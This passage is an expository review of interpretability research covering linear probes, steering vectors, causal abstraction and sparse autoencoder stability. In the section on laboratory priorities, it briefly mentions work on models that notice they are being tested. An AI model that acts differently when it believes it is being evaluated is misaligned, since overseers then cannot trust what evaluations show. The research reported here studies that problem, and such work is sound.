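In other autoencoders for functions, the input and output are functions but the code is a finite vector. *Reconstructing Multi-Scale Physical Fields from Extremely Sparse Measurements with an Autoencoder-Diffusion Cascade* (2025) uses one to reconstruct a physical field from a few measurements. The encoder averages features of the measurements, so it accepts any number of them in any order. The decoder takes the resulting vector and a position, and returns the field's value there. This autoencoder also works at different resolutions,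 so working across resolutions does not require function-valued codes. But its code has no map of where each concept appears, so any information about location has to be mixed into the vector.

### How the claim changed

The 2025 version of *Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* instead examined whether neural operators recover the same concepts as ordinary networks. The motivation was the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks with different architectures converge on similar representations. This version already included the linear operator between function spaces, the Fourier autoencoder and lifting. The experiments used only artificial data, and the authors credited lifting and operator layers with faster learning, better recovery of smooth concepts and the ability to handle new resolutions.

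In a 2026 revision, Tolooshams and colleagues no longer cite the work on convergence between architectures. They present the functional representation hypothesis as a standalone account of concepts, separate concept sparsity from domain sparsity, and add experiments on images. They now attribute the method's distinctive advantages to function-valued codes and domain sparsity, rather than to lifting or the Fourier layers.

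They also state more clearly where the method should not work. It suits data in which neighbouring points are related and the same pattern can appear in several places, such as images and recordings. For tables of unrelated measurements or highly irregular data, they say an ordinary sparse autoencoder may be better.

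## What a successful probe or intervention shows

A linear probe can succeed even when a concept is not stored along one direction, as with the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A high score may not even show that the network has learned anything about the concept, because a network with random weights can sometimes score just as well.

### Why random networks can pass

Suppose a layer computes many random functions of its input, such as cosines of random weighted sums. No single function measures the concept being probed for, but a linear probe can approximate almost any smooth function of the input with a weighted sum of enough of them. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) prove a version of this classical result in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*

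They assume that a concept's value *z*(*x*) equals the average of *βψ*(*x*) over all possible random features *ψ*, where each feature has its own weight *β*. A layer with *d* features contains only a random sample of them, but a probe can compute the sample average:

*ẑ*(*x*) = (*β*₁*ψ*₁(*x*) + *β*₂*ψ*₂(*x*) + … + *β_dψ_d*(*x*)) / *d*

As in an opinion poll, a larger sample gives a better estimate. If no feature exceeds *K* in size and the squared weights average at most *R*², the expected squared error is at most *K*²*R*²/*d*, where *d* is the layer's width. Concepts that are harder to build from the features have a larger *R*, so they need a wider layer for the same error bound.

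As *d* grows, the average product of two inputs' features approaches a fixed function of the two inputs, called a kernel. Each kernel has its own space of functions, usually infinite-dimensional. In the limit, a linear probe can read every concept in that space with no error, even though only the probe has been trained.

Kutluozen and colleagues simulated this with two concepts, each a random number between −1 and 1. They computed 256 random cosines from the two numbers and fed them into a small, untrained ReLU network. Probes recovered both concepts almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide, much narrower than the layers of large language models, which have thousands of units.

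### Predicting activations from concepts

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further measurements. Reverse predictivity is the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the concepts explains:

*R*²_rev = 1 − (average of ‖*f* − *Wz* − *μ*‖²) / (average of ‖*f* − *f̄*‖²)

Here *f* is the activation, *f̄* is its average, *z* is the list of concept values, and *W* and *μ* are the matrix and constant vector that fit best.

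For example, suppose *t* is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and a layer maps it to (*t*, 10*t*²). A probe can recover *t* perfectly from the first entry. But that entry has a variance of 0.67, while the second has a variance of 22.2 and is uncorrelated with *t*. Reverse predictivity is therefore 0.67/22.9, or about 0.03.

This score has a ceiling, because a linear function of *r* independent concepts can explain at most the variance along the activations' top *r* principal components. In the example, the top component is the second entry, which has 97% of the variance, so the layer's score is only 3% of its ceiling.

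Spectral concentration is the share of variance that is linear in the concepts, averaged over the top *r* components. It is zero in the example because the top component contains only *t*². Out-of-distribution transfer measures whether a probe trained under one condition still works under another. In the simulation, the probes were trained on points near the centre of the square of possible values and tested on points near its edges.

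At a width of 1,024, the simulated networks gave these results:

| Network | Ordinary probe | Reverse predictivity | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | Near 1 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | About 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Weight decay penalizes large weights during training. Reading a concept from a direction with little variance requires large weights, so Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushes concepts into the directions with the most variance. Spectral concentration and transfer differed more clearly between trained and untrained networks at smaller widths.

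### Six vision models

The next experiment tested six vision transformers, which turn an image into activations. DINOv2 and three sizes of DINOv3 were trained on unlabelled images, DeiT on labelled images, and CLIP on images with captions. The test images were computer-drawn scenes in two visual styles, with 10,000 images in each style. The concepts were 12 numbers giving the positions of four people and two animals.

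Each cell below gives the trained model's score, then an untrained copy's score. Transfer is the correlation between true and predicted positions when a probe trained on one style is tested on the other.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Reverse predictivity | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
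| DINOv3 base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

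Training clearly matters, since the untrained copies do worse even on the ordinary probe and their reverse scores are lower by a factor of 7 to 11. At these widths, a good probe score is easier to get than it seems, but width alone doesn't guarantee one. Even in the trained models, the 12 positions account for at most 26% of the variance. Larger DINOv3 models have better probe scores but lower reverse scores, perhaps because they represent more besides the positions.

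A low reverse score is not evidence against linear representation. If an activation were the sum of 1,200 independent concepts with equal variance, each with its own fixed direction, any 12 would explain only 1% of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues test the stronger claim that the chosen concepts dominate the activations. They acknowledge that their measures undervalue concepts in superposition.

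Reverse predictivity can be low even when a layer encodes a concept faithfully, if the encoding is curved. Suppose a layer stores only an angle, as a point on a circle. If the researcher describes the angle by a number from −180 to 180 degrees, reverse predictivity is only about 0.30, because a straight line fits a circle badly. It rises to 1 when the researcher uses the angle's sine and cosine instead. On three standard image datasets, changing how the concepts were coded reversed the comparison between trained and untrained models in two of six cases.

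High scores can also be misleading, because a network can score well just by staying close to its input. On simple drawings of a single object, the raw pixels had a reverse score of 0.84, because the object's size and the scene's colours account for most of the variation between images. On the same drawings, an untrained DINOv3 scored 0.67 and the trained one only 0.11.

### Why steering can succeed

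Steering provides evidence that a probe cannot, because the output changes only if later layers respond to the added vector. But many different vectors can produce the same response.

Suppose the layers after the toy layer use only the cat reading, which they compute with the probe vector (0, 1.25). Adding any of (0.6, 0.8), (0, 0.8) or (−5, 0.8) raises this reading by 1, so all three vectors steer the model identically, even though only (0.6, 0.8) is the vector that writes "mentions a cat".

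*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves a general version of this for small steps. Adding a small vector *v* to the activation changes the output by about *Jv*, where *J* is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the activation. Adding any vector *v*₀ with *Jv*₀ = 0 to the steering vector therefore leaves the steered output the same to first order.

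They also steered two language models toward traits such as formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, steering vectors computed in two different ways had a cosine of −0.54 but similar effects. These experiments are less convincing than the proof, because vectors too weak to affect the output much would also have similar effects.

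Steering can also produce the right answer without writing that answer into the activation. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are the average activation on prompts with examples of a task minus the average on prompts without them. Adding the vector for "give the opposite" can make a model produce antonyms of new words.

Nadaf compared steering with function vectors to the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding to an earlier layer's activation to rank possible next tokens. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though no layer had the correct answer among the lens's top ten tokens more than 10% of the time. A small nonlinear probe could find the answer in five of these ten cases. Function vectors worked best in early layers, but answers became readable only near the final layer. This suggests that the vector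 selects a task and later layers compute the answer.

### Why steering can fail

Steering can fail at one layer because that layer's activations are not yet aligned with the output. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, compared 24 binary concepts in five models and found that the logit lens's best accuracy on a concept had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect on that concept.

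For questions about countries and capitals in Gemma 2 2B, a nonlinear readout recovered every answer at its best layer, while the lens recovered only 28%. At the middle layer, the lens recovered none and steering had no effect. Billa calls such concepts nonlinearly encoded, but the lens applies only one linear map, the unembedding. A concept with its own direction would also fail this test if later layers still had to map that direction to the output.

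A direction that a probe can read may still be a poor target for steering. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examines medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A linear probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. None of the 29 steering set-ups tested produced a reliable improvement.

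Erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while random erasures did not lower it, so the signal probably overlaps with information the model needs to answer. But the probe was only slightly better than guessing, so the failure provides little evidence about concepts that probes detect accurately.

The steering vector itself may also be a bad estimate. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured how cleanly the training examples separate:

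signal-to-noise ratio = ‖*m*₊ − *m*₋‖² / (*V*₊ + *V*₋)

Here *m*₊ and *m*₋ are the average activations for examples with and without the target behaviour, and *V*₊ and *V*₋ are the total variances within the two groups. Steerability is how fast the model's preference for the target answer rises with steering strength. Across six models and 38 datasets, steerability had a correlation of 0.76 with the signal-to-noise ratio.

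To find out why, they built artificial activations from known, overlapping directions. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the computed steering vector matched the true one, and almost no relation to how much the directions overlapped. Steering may therefore fail because the examples are too noisy to reveal a direction that exists.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether steering is unreliable because its form does not match the model's representations. The experiment cannot test the possibility that a concept has no single direction, because every artificial concept had one, and the results on real models are only correlations.

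### Why unrestricted maps prove too much

A more demanding kind of intervention tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function that expresses an activation in new coordinates. They copy some of these coordinates from one input's activation into another's, convert the result back, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm. If it does, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers usually use a rotation as the map, and so assume that each variable in the algorithm has its own linear subspace.

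*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes that no two inputs produce the same activation and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. It also assumes a countable set of inputs and enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps.

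Under these conditions, a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. For each pair of inputs, identified by their activations, it can return an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer after the swap. The match then comes from the map, so it provides no evidence about how the network works.

In one experiment, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and a language model has to name Juana. Nonlinear maps matched an algorithm for this task to randomly initialized models with 100% accuracy, even though these models could not do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, a linear map came close to a perfect match only after the model was trained, and the map's accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

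Keeping some linear restriction is useful in practice because it makes it possible for a test to fail, but it does not show that networks represent concepts linearly. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify their intuition that the linear result supports the hypothesis. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, but researchers who try only linear maps are unlikely to find one. Testing on new cases is another safeguard. The learned map matched poorly when the test sentences contained names absent from training.

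Even linear maps can create a false match, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show. Consider a layer whose first entry is −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female one, while its second entry makes the verb singular if negative and plural if positive. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), so both take "is". Now read gender with (1, 0) and write it with (1, 1.5). Copying the woman's gender into the man's activation gives

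(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1.5) = (1, 2),

and the verb becomes "are". The intervention makes gender appear to control verb number, although the model never uses it that way.

The researchers produced this effect in the language model Pythia-1B using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. The same kind of map also appeared to locate the carried 1 that Llama 3.1 8B might use to add two-digit numbers. Altering this apparent carry changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But deleting the two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely relied on it.

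A map of the subspace showed why the intervention worked. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer. In a case of real dependence, where the verb form depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, ordinary activations already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb.

### What would settle a claim about one concept

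One layer of Pythia-1B might represent a subject's number, singular or plural, as a direction. The first test is whether a linear probe can read the number from that layer. Lee and colleagues list the claim that a linear probe can read a concept as the measurement version of the hypothesis. The probe should work on nouns and sentence patterns that were not in its training data, and do better than a probe on an untrained copy of the model. If no linear probe succeeds, number is not linearly accessible at that layer. It could still have its own direction, because a linear probe can fail when many directions overlap.

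A test of linear representation has to predict activations from concepts. To test grammatical number, for example, researchers could record other properties that vary between the sentences, such as tense, and estimate the vector that turns a singular activation into a plural one. They could then check whether the same vector works for new combinations of nouns, tenses and contexts. If the required vector changes with the tense, the model does not represent number by one fixed direction, even if a probe reads number accurately. For a concept with many values, such as the year, they could also compare how well a straight line and various curves predict activations for years left out of the fit. This comparison is fairer than judging either fit by its raw score, because unrelated concepts add about the same unexplained variance to both.

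To steer a model between singular and plural verbs, researchers can use the vector that separates singular from plural activations instead of searching for any vector that changes the verb. Adding it should change "is" to "are", even for nouns that weren't used to estimate it, without changing the verb's tense or the gender of a later pronoun. Random vectors of the same length should have much less effect.

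To rule out a false match, researchers would check that ordinary singular and plural activations already lie where the model produces the matching verbs. They would also replace the activation's value along the direction with its average over singular and plural sentences, which should damage subject-verb agreement if the model uses that direction. If agreement survives, the result is harder to interpret, because other parts of the model may compensate.

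If the probe and the interventions succeed but the vector varies with context, the number is linearly accessible and the model uses it, but the fixed-direction claim is false. If one vector passes every test, the claim holds for that model and layer on the kinds of sentences tested.

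## Whether sparse autoencoders find a fixed set of concepts

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer find only some of the same directions. If the layer gives each concept its own direction, they should all find the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries of about 131,000 atoms for one part of Llama 3 8B. The training runs differed only in the seed, a number that determines the random starting weights, yet only 30% of the atoms were shared. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break activations down, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

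### Which atoms survive a new seed

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured this atom by atom in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 atoms, on one layer of GPT-2. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest weights for each activation, here 64, and sets the rest to zero, so it has no sparsity penalty. All 96 were trained on the same activations in the same order, so only their initial parameters differed.

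Two atoms counted as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 52% of atoms were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

The unstable atoms have less effect on the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable atoms. Removing stable atoms damaged the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable atoms to make up for their rarity. Unstable atoms also tended to respond to spelling. Automatically written descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable atoms and 11% of stable ones.

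More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of atoms were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The older design, which uses ReLU and a penalty on the weights, was much more consistent at similar sparsity. Only 0.3% of its atoms were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

Autoencoders trained with different seeds can learn different atoms that span a similar subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable atoms occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and that this part was similar across runs. They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, while an atom for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. Many different sets of atoms can reconstruct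 the points in a plane, and each run learned a different set. This shows how instability can arise, although Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable atom in GPT-2.

### Why broad concepts split

The atoms in a dictionary also change with its size. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, describes an early example involving base64, a way of writing data as text. A small dictionary had one atom for base64, and a larger one had several narrower atoms, including one for base64 digits and one for base64 letters. Researchers call this feature splitting. In the related problem of feature absorption, the broad atom remains but is no longer active on cases a narrower atom covers.

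The sparsity penalty is enough to cause both. Suppose a layer has three perpendicular directions of length 1, *p* for "pet", *d* for "dog" and *c* for "cat", and a text about a dog produces *p* + *d*. A dictionary with the atoms *p* and *d* rebuilds this with two weights of 1, so the penalty is 2*λ*. A dictionary with the merged atom (*p* + *d*)/√2 uses one weight of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41*λ*. The same holds for cats, so training favours a "pet dog" atom and a "pet cat" atom over a separate "pet" atom. If texts about rabbits keep the "pet" atom in use, it will be active for rabbits but not for dogs or cats.

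Dorrell proves that this is unavoidable for any optimal dictionary trained with such a penalty. For two atoms *i* and *j* that are each sometimes inactive, optimality constrains the angle *θ* between them. On each input where *i* is inactive, *j*'s relative deviation is its weight minus its average weight over all inputs, divided by that average. Optimality requires −cos *θ* to lie within the range of these deviations. If *j* is active only when *i* is, its weight is zero on all these inputs, so every deviation is −1. The cosine must then be 1, so the two atoms point the same way and are the same atom. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a "pet" atom and a "dog" atom that is active only alongside it, even if the network represents both concepts.

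### Readable atoms from untrained networks

Researchers often judge a dictionary by automated interpretability scores. A language model reads texts on which an atom is active and writes a description of the atom. A model then uses the description to predict where the atom is active in other texts, and the score measures how accurate those predictions are.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores for the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for copies with random weights. The random copies scored lower among the smallest models, but the gap narrowed with size, and the scores overlapped for the largest model. In a control, the researchers replaced each token's input with new random numbers every time the token occurred, and scores fell to about chance.

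A possible explanation is that text is already sparse, because any given word is rare, and a random network passes this structure on. However, the atoms in random networks responded to one token or a few at every depth, whereas those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores do not measure how abstract a feature is.

Stability across seeds is a better test here than description scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable atoms disappeared, although the descriptions could still score well. The stable half of GPT-2's dictionary therefore depends on something the model learned.

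### The theory of atomic features

The three researchers who proved the capacity bounds for linear probes have since argued that unstable dictionaries are compatible with a fixed set of concepts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, adopt as their postulate the equation for linear representation that underlies those bounds:

*f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*) for every input *x*

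The matrix *A* has *M* columns of length 1, one for each atomic feature. The code *z*(*x*) has at most *K* nonzero entries, none of them negative. The postulate also requires that, for some fixed *γ* above zero,

‖*Av*‖ ≥ *γ*‖*v*‖

for every list *v* with at most 2*K* nonzero entries. The difference between two codes is such a list, so two different codes can never produce the same activation.

Peng and colleagues then assume that the inputs include every combination of *K* concepts, at sufficiently varied strengths. Under these conditions they prove a uniqueness theorem about any rival dictionary that also rebuilds every activation exactly and meets the same separation condition:

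- It cannot use fewer than *K* atoms per input.
- If it has *M* atoms and uses *K* per input, it is the same dictionary in a different order.
- If it has fewer than *M* atoms, some input needs at least 2*K* of them.

Suppose *K* is 1 and the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Dropping the third atom leaves a smaller dictionary that is still exact, but any input with the third concept needs both remaining atoms instead of one.

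The proof of the last part links each true atom to the rival atoms used to rebuild it. Any group of up to 2*K* true atoms is linearly independent, so rebuilding it takes at least as many rival atoms as it has members. Any *K* true atoms can occur together, so all the rival atoms used to rebuild them must fit within the rival's limit for one input. Peng and colleagues show that if this limit is below 2*K*, each true atom can be matched to a different rival atom, so the rival dictionary must have at least *M* atoms. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and provide computer-checkable proofs in Lean.

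The theorem does not rule out other dictionaries with more than *M* atoms. It also does not apply directly to real autoencoders, which probably have too few atoms and rebuild activations only approximately. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let *pᵢ* be the share of inputs on which atomic feature *i* is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all features except the *m* most common. A dictionary of *m* atoms recovers feature *i* if

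*pᵢ* ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*)

for some constant *C* that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. The dictionary must use the right *K* and have an error within a fixed factor of the best possible. Each feature must also sometimes be active without any given other one. As dictionaries grow, *T*(*m*) shrinks, so they should recover more and more features, starting with the most common. The guarantee is weak. If the shares fall with the square of a feature's rank, the number of features certain to be recovered grows only like √*m*, although simulated autoencoders recovered many more. A separate version of the theorem covers hierarchies and predicts that a large enough dictionary will have an atom that is active whenever the broad concept is present, as well as atoms for the narrower ones.

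### Testing the theory on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 atoms on embeddings of about 90 million texts. They again counted two atoms as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

The first prediction is that many atoms in a small dictionary will reappear in all larger ones. Of the 4,096 atoms in one dictionary size, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. For three sizes of Gemini dictionary, the researchers also trained a second copy with a different seed:

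| Atoms in the dictionary | 512 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched with another seed | 470 (92%) | 3,564 (87%) | 17,856 (54%) |
| Matched in every larger dictionary | 303 (59%) | 2,974 (73%) | 15,881 (48%) |

Almost half the atoms in the largest of these dictionaries have no match in its copy, much as Paulo and Belrose would expect. But the number of shared atoms keeps rising with dictionary size, as the recovery principle predicts. More common atoms were more likely to persist, especially in the larger dictionaries.

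The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different data will share atoms for the concepts common to both. Across pairs of five training sets, between 26% and 59% of atoms matched. Principal components, the baseline, matched at most 15% of the time and usually about 1%. One training set contains all the others, so the highest figures may partly reflect shared texts. Principal components are also a weak baseline, because they must be perpendicular and depend directly on how the data vary.

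The third prediction is that broad concepts lost to splitting will return in larger dictionaries. For words beginning with "a", the table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which the best "a" atom was active:

| Atoms in the dictionary | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

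In the middle dictionary, separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed most of those words. Peng and colleagues call such atoms molecules, because each mixes the direction for "a" with the direction for a longer beginning. The largest dictionary had an atom for "a" and separate atoms for the longer beginnings. On average, dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms were also best at identifying categories at every level of three hierarchies (word beginnings, places and species).

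The "a" atom may have come back because the largest dictionary could use more atoms per input, rather than because of its size. The dictionary with 2,048 atoms could use 32 per input, and the largest could use 128. When the smaller dictionaries could also use 128, the dip disappeared. This fits Dorrell's theorem, which concerns a penalty on the weights. Such a penalty penalizes every extra active atom, whereas a TopK autoencoder can use a second atom without penalty until it reaches its limit. A dictionary with a high limit can therefore keep both "pet" and "dog".

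All of these tests used embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual streams of language models next. The GPT-2 experiment gives some idea of what to expect there. On average, its atoms had about a 75% chance of reappearing under another seed, which is between the Gemini figures for smaller and larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose's figure for Llama is much lower, at 30%, but their dictionary was also larger.

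### Encoders that miss the right code

An autoencoder can fail to find even concepts that have fixed directions, partly because its encoder computes every weight in a single pass. For example, if the atoms are *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0.8, 0.6) and *c* = (0, 1), and the activation is 4*a* + *c* = (4, 1), the dot products with the atoms are 4, 3.8 and 1. An encoder that keeps the two largest will choose *a* and *b*, although the activation is made from *a* and *c*.

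An iterative method called matching pursuit avoids this mistake. It picks *a*, subtracts 4*a* and compares the remainder, (0, 1), with the atoms again. The dot products are now 0, 0.6 and 1, so it picks *c* and rebuilds the activation exactly. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an autoencoder that works this way and trained it on images of handwritten digits in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. It tended to start with an atom resembling a whole digit and then add pen strokes, while the single-pass autoencoders showed little sign of this hierarchy. Costa and colleagues argue that single-pass encoders favour nearly perpendicular atoms, which makes related concepts harder to find.

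*Stop Probing, Start Coding* examines the amortisation gap, which is the accuracy lost by using a single pass. On artificial activations, autoencoders did badly with combinations of concepts not seen together in training. The iterative method that had beaten linear probes in the same study did far better, but it used the true dictionary. Running it on the autoencoder's learned dictionary did not close the gap. The main fault was that the learned dictionary's atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions. Older methods that alternate between finding codes and improving the dictionary did better when there were few concepts, but also failed when there were many.

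Every concept in these experiments had a fixed direction by construction. Training can miss directions that exist, so a wrong or unstable dictionary is weak evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Iterative coding may still be useful in practice. With dictionaries learned for Gemma 2 2B, it beat TopK autoencoders on all eight classification datasets tested.

### Dictionaries that break up curves

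Dictionaries can also differ because a curved feature can be represented in more than one way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two clean ways to represent a curve with atoms. In the first, a small fixed group of atoms spans the curve's subspace, and their weights change smoothly as the concept changes value. In the second, each atom covers a short stretch of the curve, as the ten atoms for character counts did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

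Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealized encoder will find the first solution if the dictionary reconstructs the curve well, contains atoms that span exactly the right subspace, and has little overlap between atoms. For a curve in a plane, the cosine between any two atoms must be below 1/3. In tests on artificial data that combined several known shapes, the outcome depended on how many atoms could be active at once. With too few, unrelated groups of atoms each covered a piece of a shape. With about four, a compact group spanned each subspace. With too many, redundant atoms were active at every point and no longer responded to specific values, which they call dilution. They find that real autoencoders tend toward dilution, mixing atoms that span a subspace with atoms that cover local stretches.

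On this account, two autoencoders trained with different seeds can both represent a curve correctly and still share few atoms, as Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders did with features in a plane. Steering with a single atom may work poorly, because it can push an activation off the curve. The curve can still be recovered by grouping atoms that are active together unusually often or unusually rarely. Similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues used to find the calendar circles, is not always enough to identify such a group.

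Dilution is evidence against reading each atom as a concept, but not against the claim that activations are sums of features. It also means that some instability would remain even with perfect training.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, according to Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving practical safety problems directly. Nanda's talk describes one such problem, the behaviour of models that notice they are being tested. Subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another worked on this problem.

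Anthropic, whose researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim for a full understanding of networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that turns activations into text. It says that sparse autoencoders have taught researchers a great deal but that their outputs still need expert interpretation. A month later, Anthropic still described sparse autoencoders as valuable and presented a new version that averages over a whole turn of conversation.

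These decisions are mostly about usefulness and urgency, so they provide little evidence about whether a fixed set of concepts exists. The laboratories also still use linear methods. Subtracting one activation from another gives a steering vector, and the Jacobian lens, one of Anthropic's newer tools for reading out concepts, applies a single linear map at each layer.

### What would count against atomic features

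The theory of atomic features is hard to falsify because nobody knows *M*, *K* or the constant *C* for a real model. A defender can always say that a missing atom was too rare or that the autoencoder had the wrong sparsity. A fair test has to fix the sparsity, the acceptable error and the threshold for a match in advance.

One such test would be to train several dictionaries of the same size on a language model's residual stream, using different seeds and a method that reaches nearly the lowest possible error. If the dictionaries reconstructed the activations equally well but differed in atoms that are active on many inputs, that would be strong evidence against atomic features. Differences in rare atoms would not be strong evidence, because the recovery principle guarantees only that common atoms are recovered.

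Another test could use the unstable atoms in GPT-2, which might be rare atomic features or arbitrary pieces of a curve. Rare features should become stable as the dictionary and its training data grow. Pieces of a curve should become shorter and more numerous, and different seeds should still divide the curve differently. However, Dorrell's analysis shows that an extremely wide dictionary trained with a penalty on the weights will eventually give every distinct direction in the data its own atom, whatever the network represents. The test should therefore fix the limit on active atoms and look for a range of dictionary sizes over which the same atoms recur. If there is no such range for the subspace the unstable atoms share, the theory fails there, even if it holds for the rest of the layer.

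## Whether function-valued codes do more than vector dictionaries

Function-valued codes store a pattern once instead of once for every place it can occur. On a fixed grid, however, the functional model is a vector dictionary, so any advantage has to come from its extra structure.

### One matrix on a fixed grid

The Fourier autoencoder's decoder convolves each concept's kernel with that concept's map and adds the results. On a grid of *n* points, convolving with a fixed kernel is the same as multiplying by a matrix whose columns are the kernel's *n* shifted copies. Putting the matrices for *p* concepts side by side gives one matrix with *n* rows and *pn* columns.

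Take a ring of four points. Let a bump kernel have the value 2 at its centre and 1 at each neighbour, and let an edge kernel have the value 1 at its own point and −1 at the next. The matrix is:

| | Bump at 0 | Bump at 1 | Bump at 2 | Bump at 3 | Edge at 0 | Edge at 1 | Edge at 2 | Edge at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Point 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
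| Point 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Point 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the bump's map is (1, 0, 2, 0) and the edge's map is (0, 1, 0, 0). Joined into one list, they are an ordinary sparse code with three nonzero weights, and the decoder returns

1 × (2, 1, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 1, 2, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, −1, 0) = (2, 4, 3, 3).

The Fourier decoder gives the same answer, and it stays linear if it drops high frequencies.

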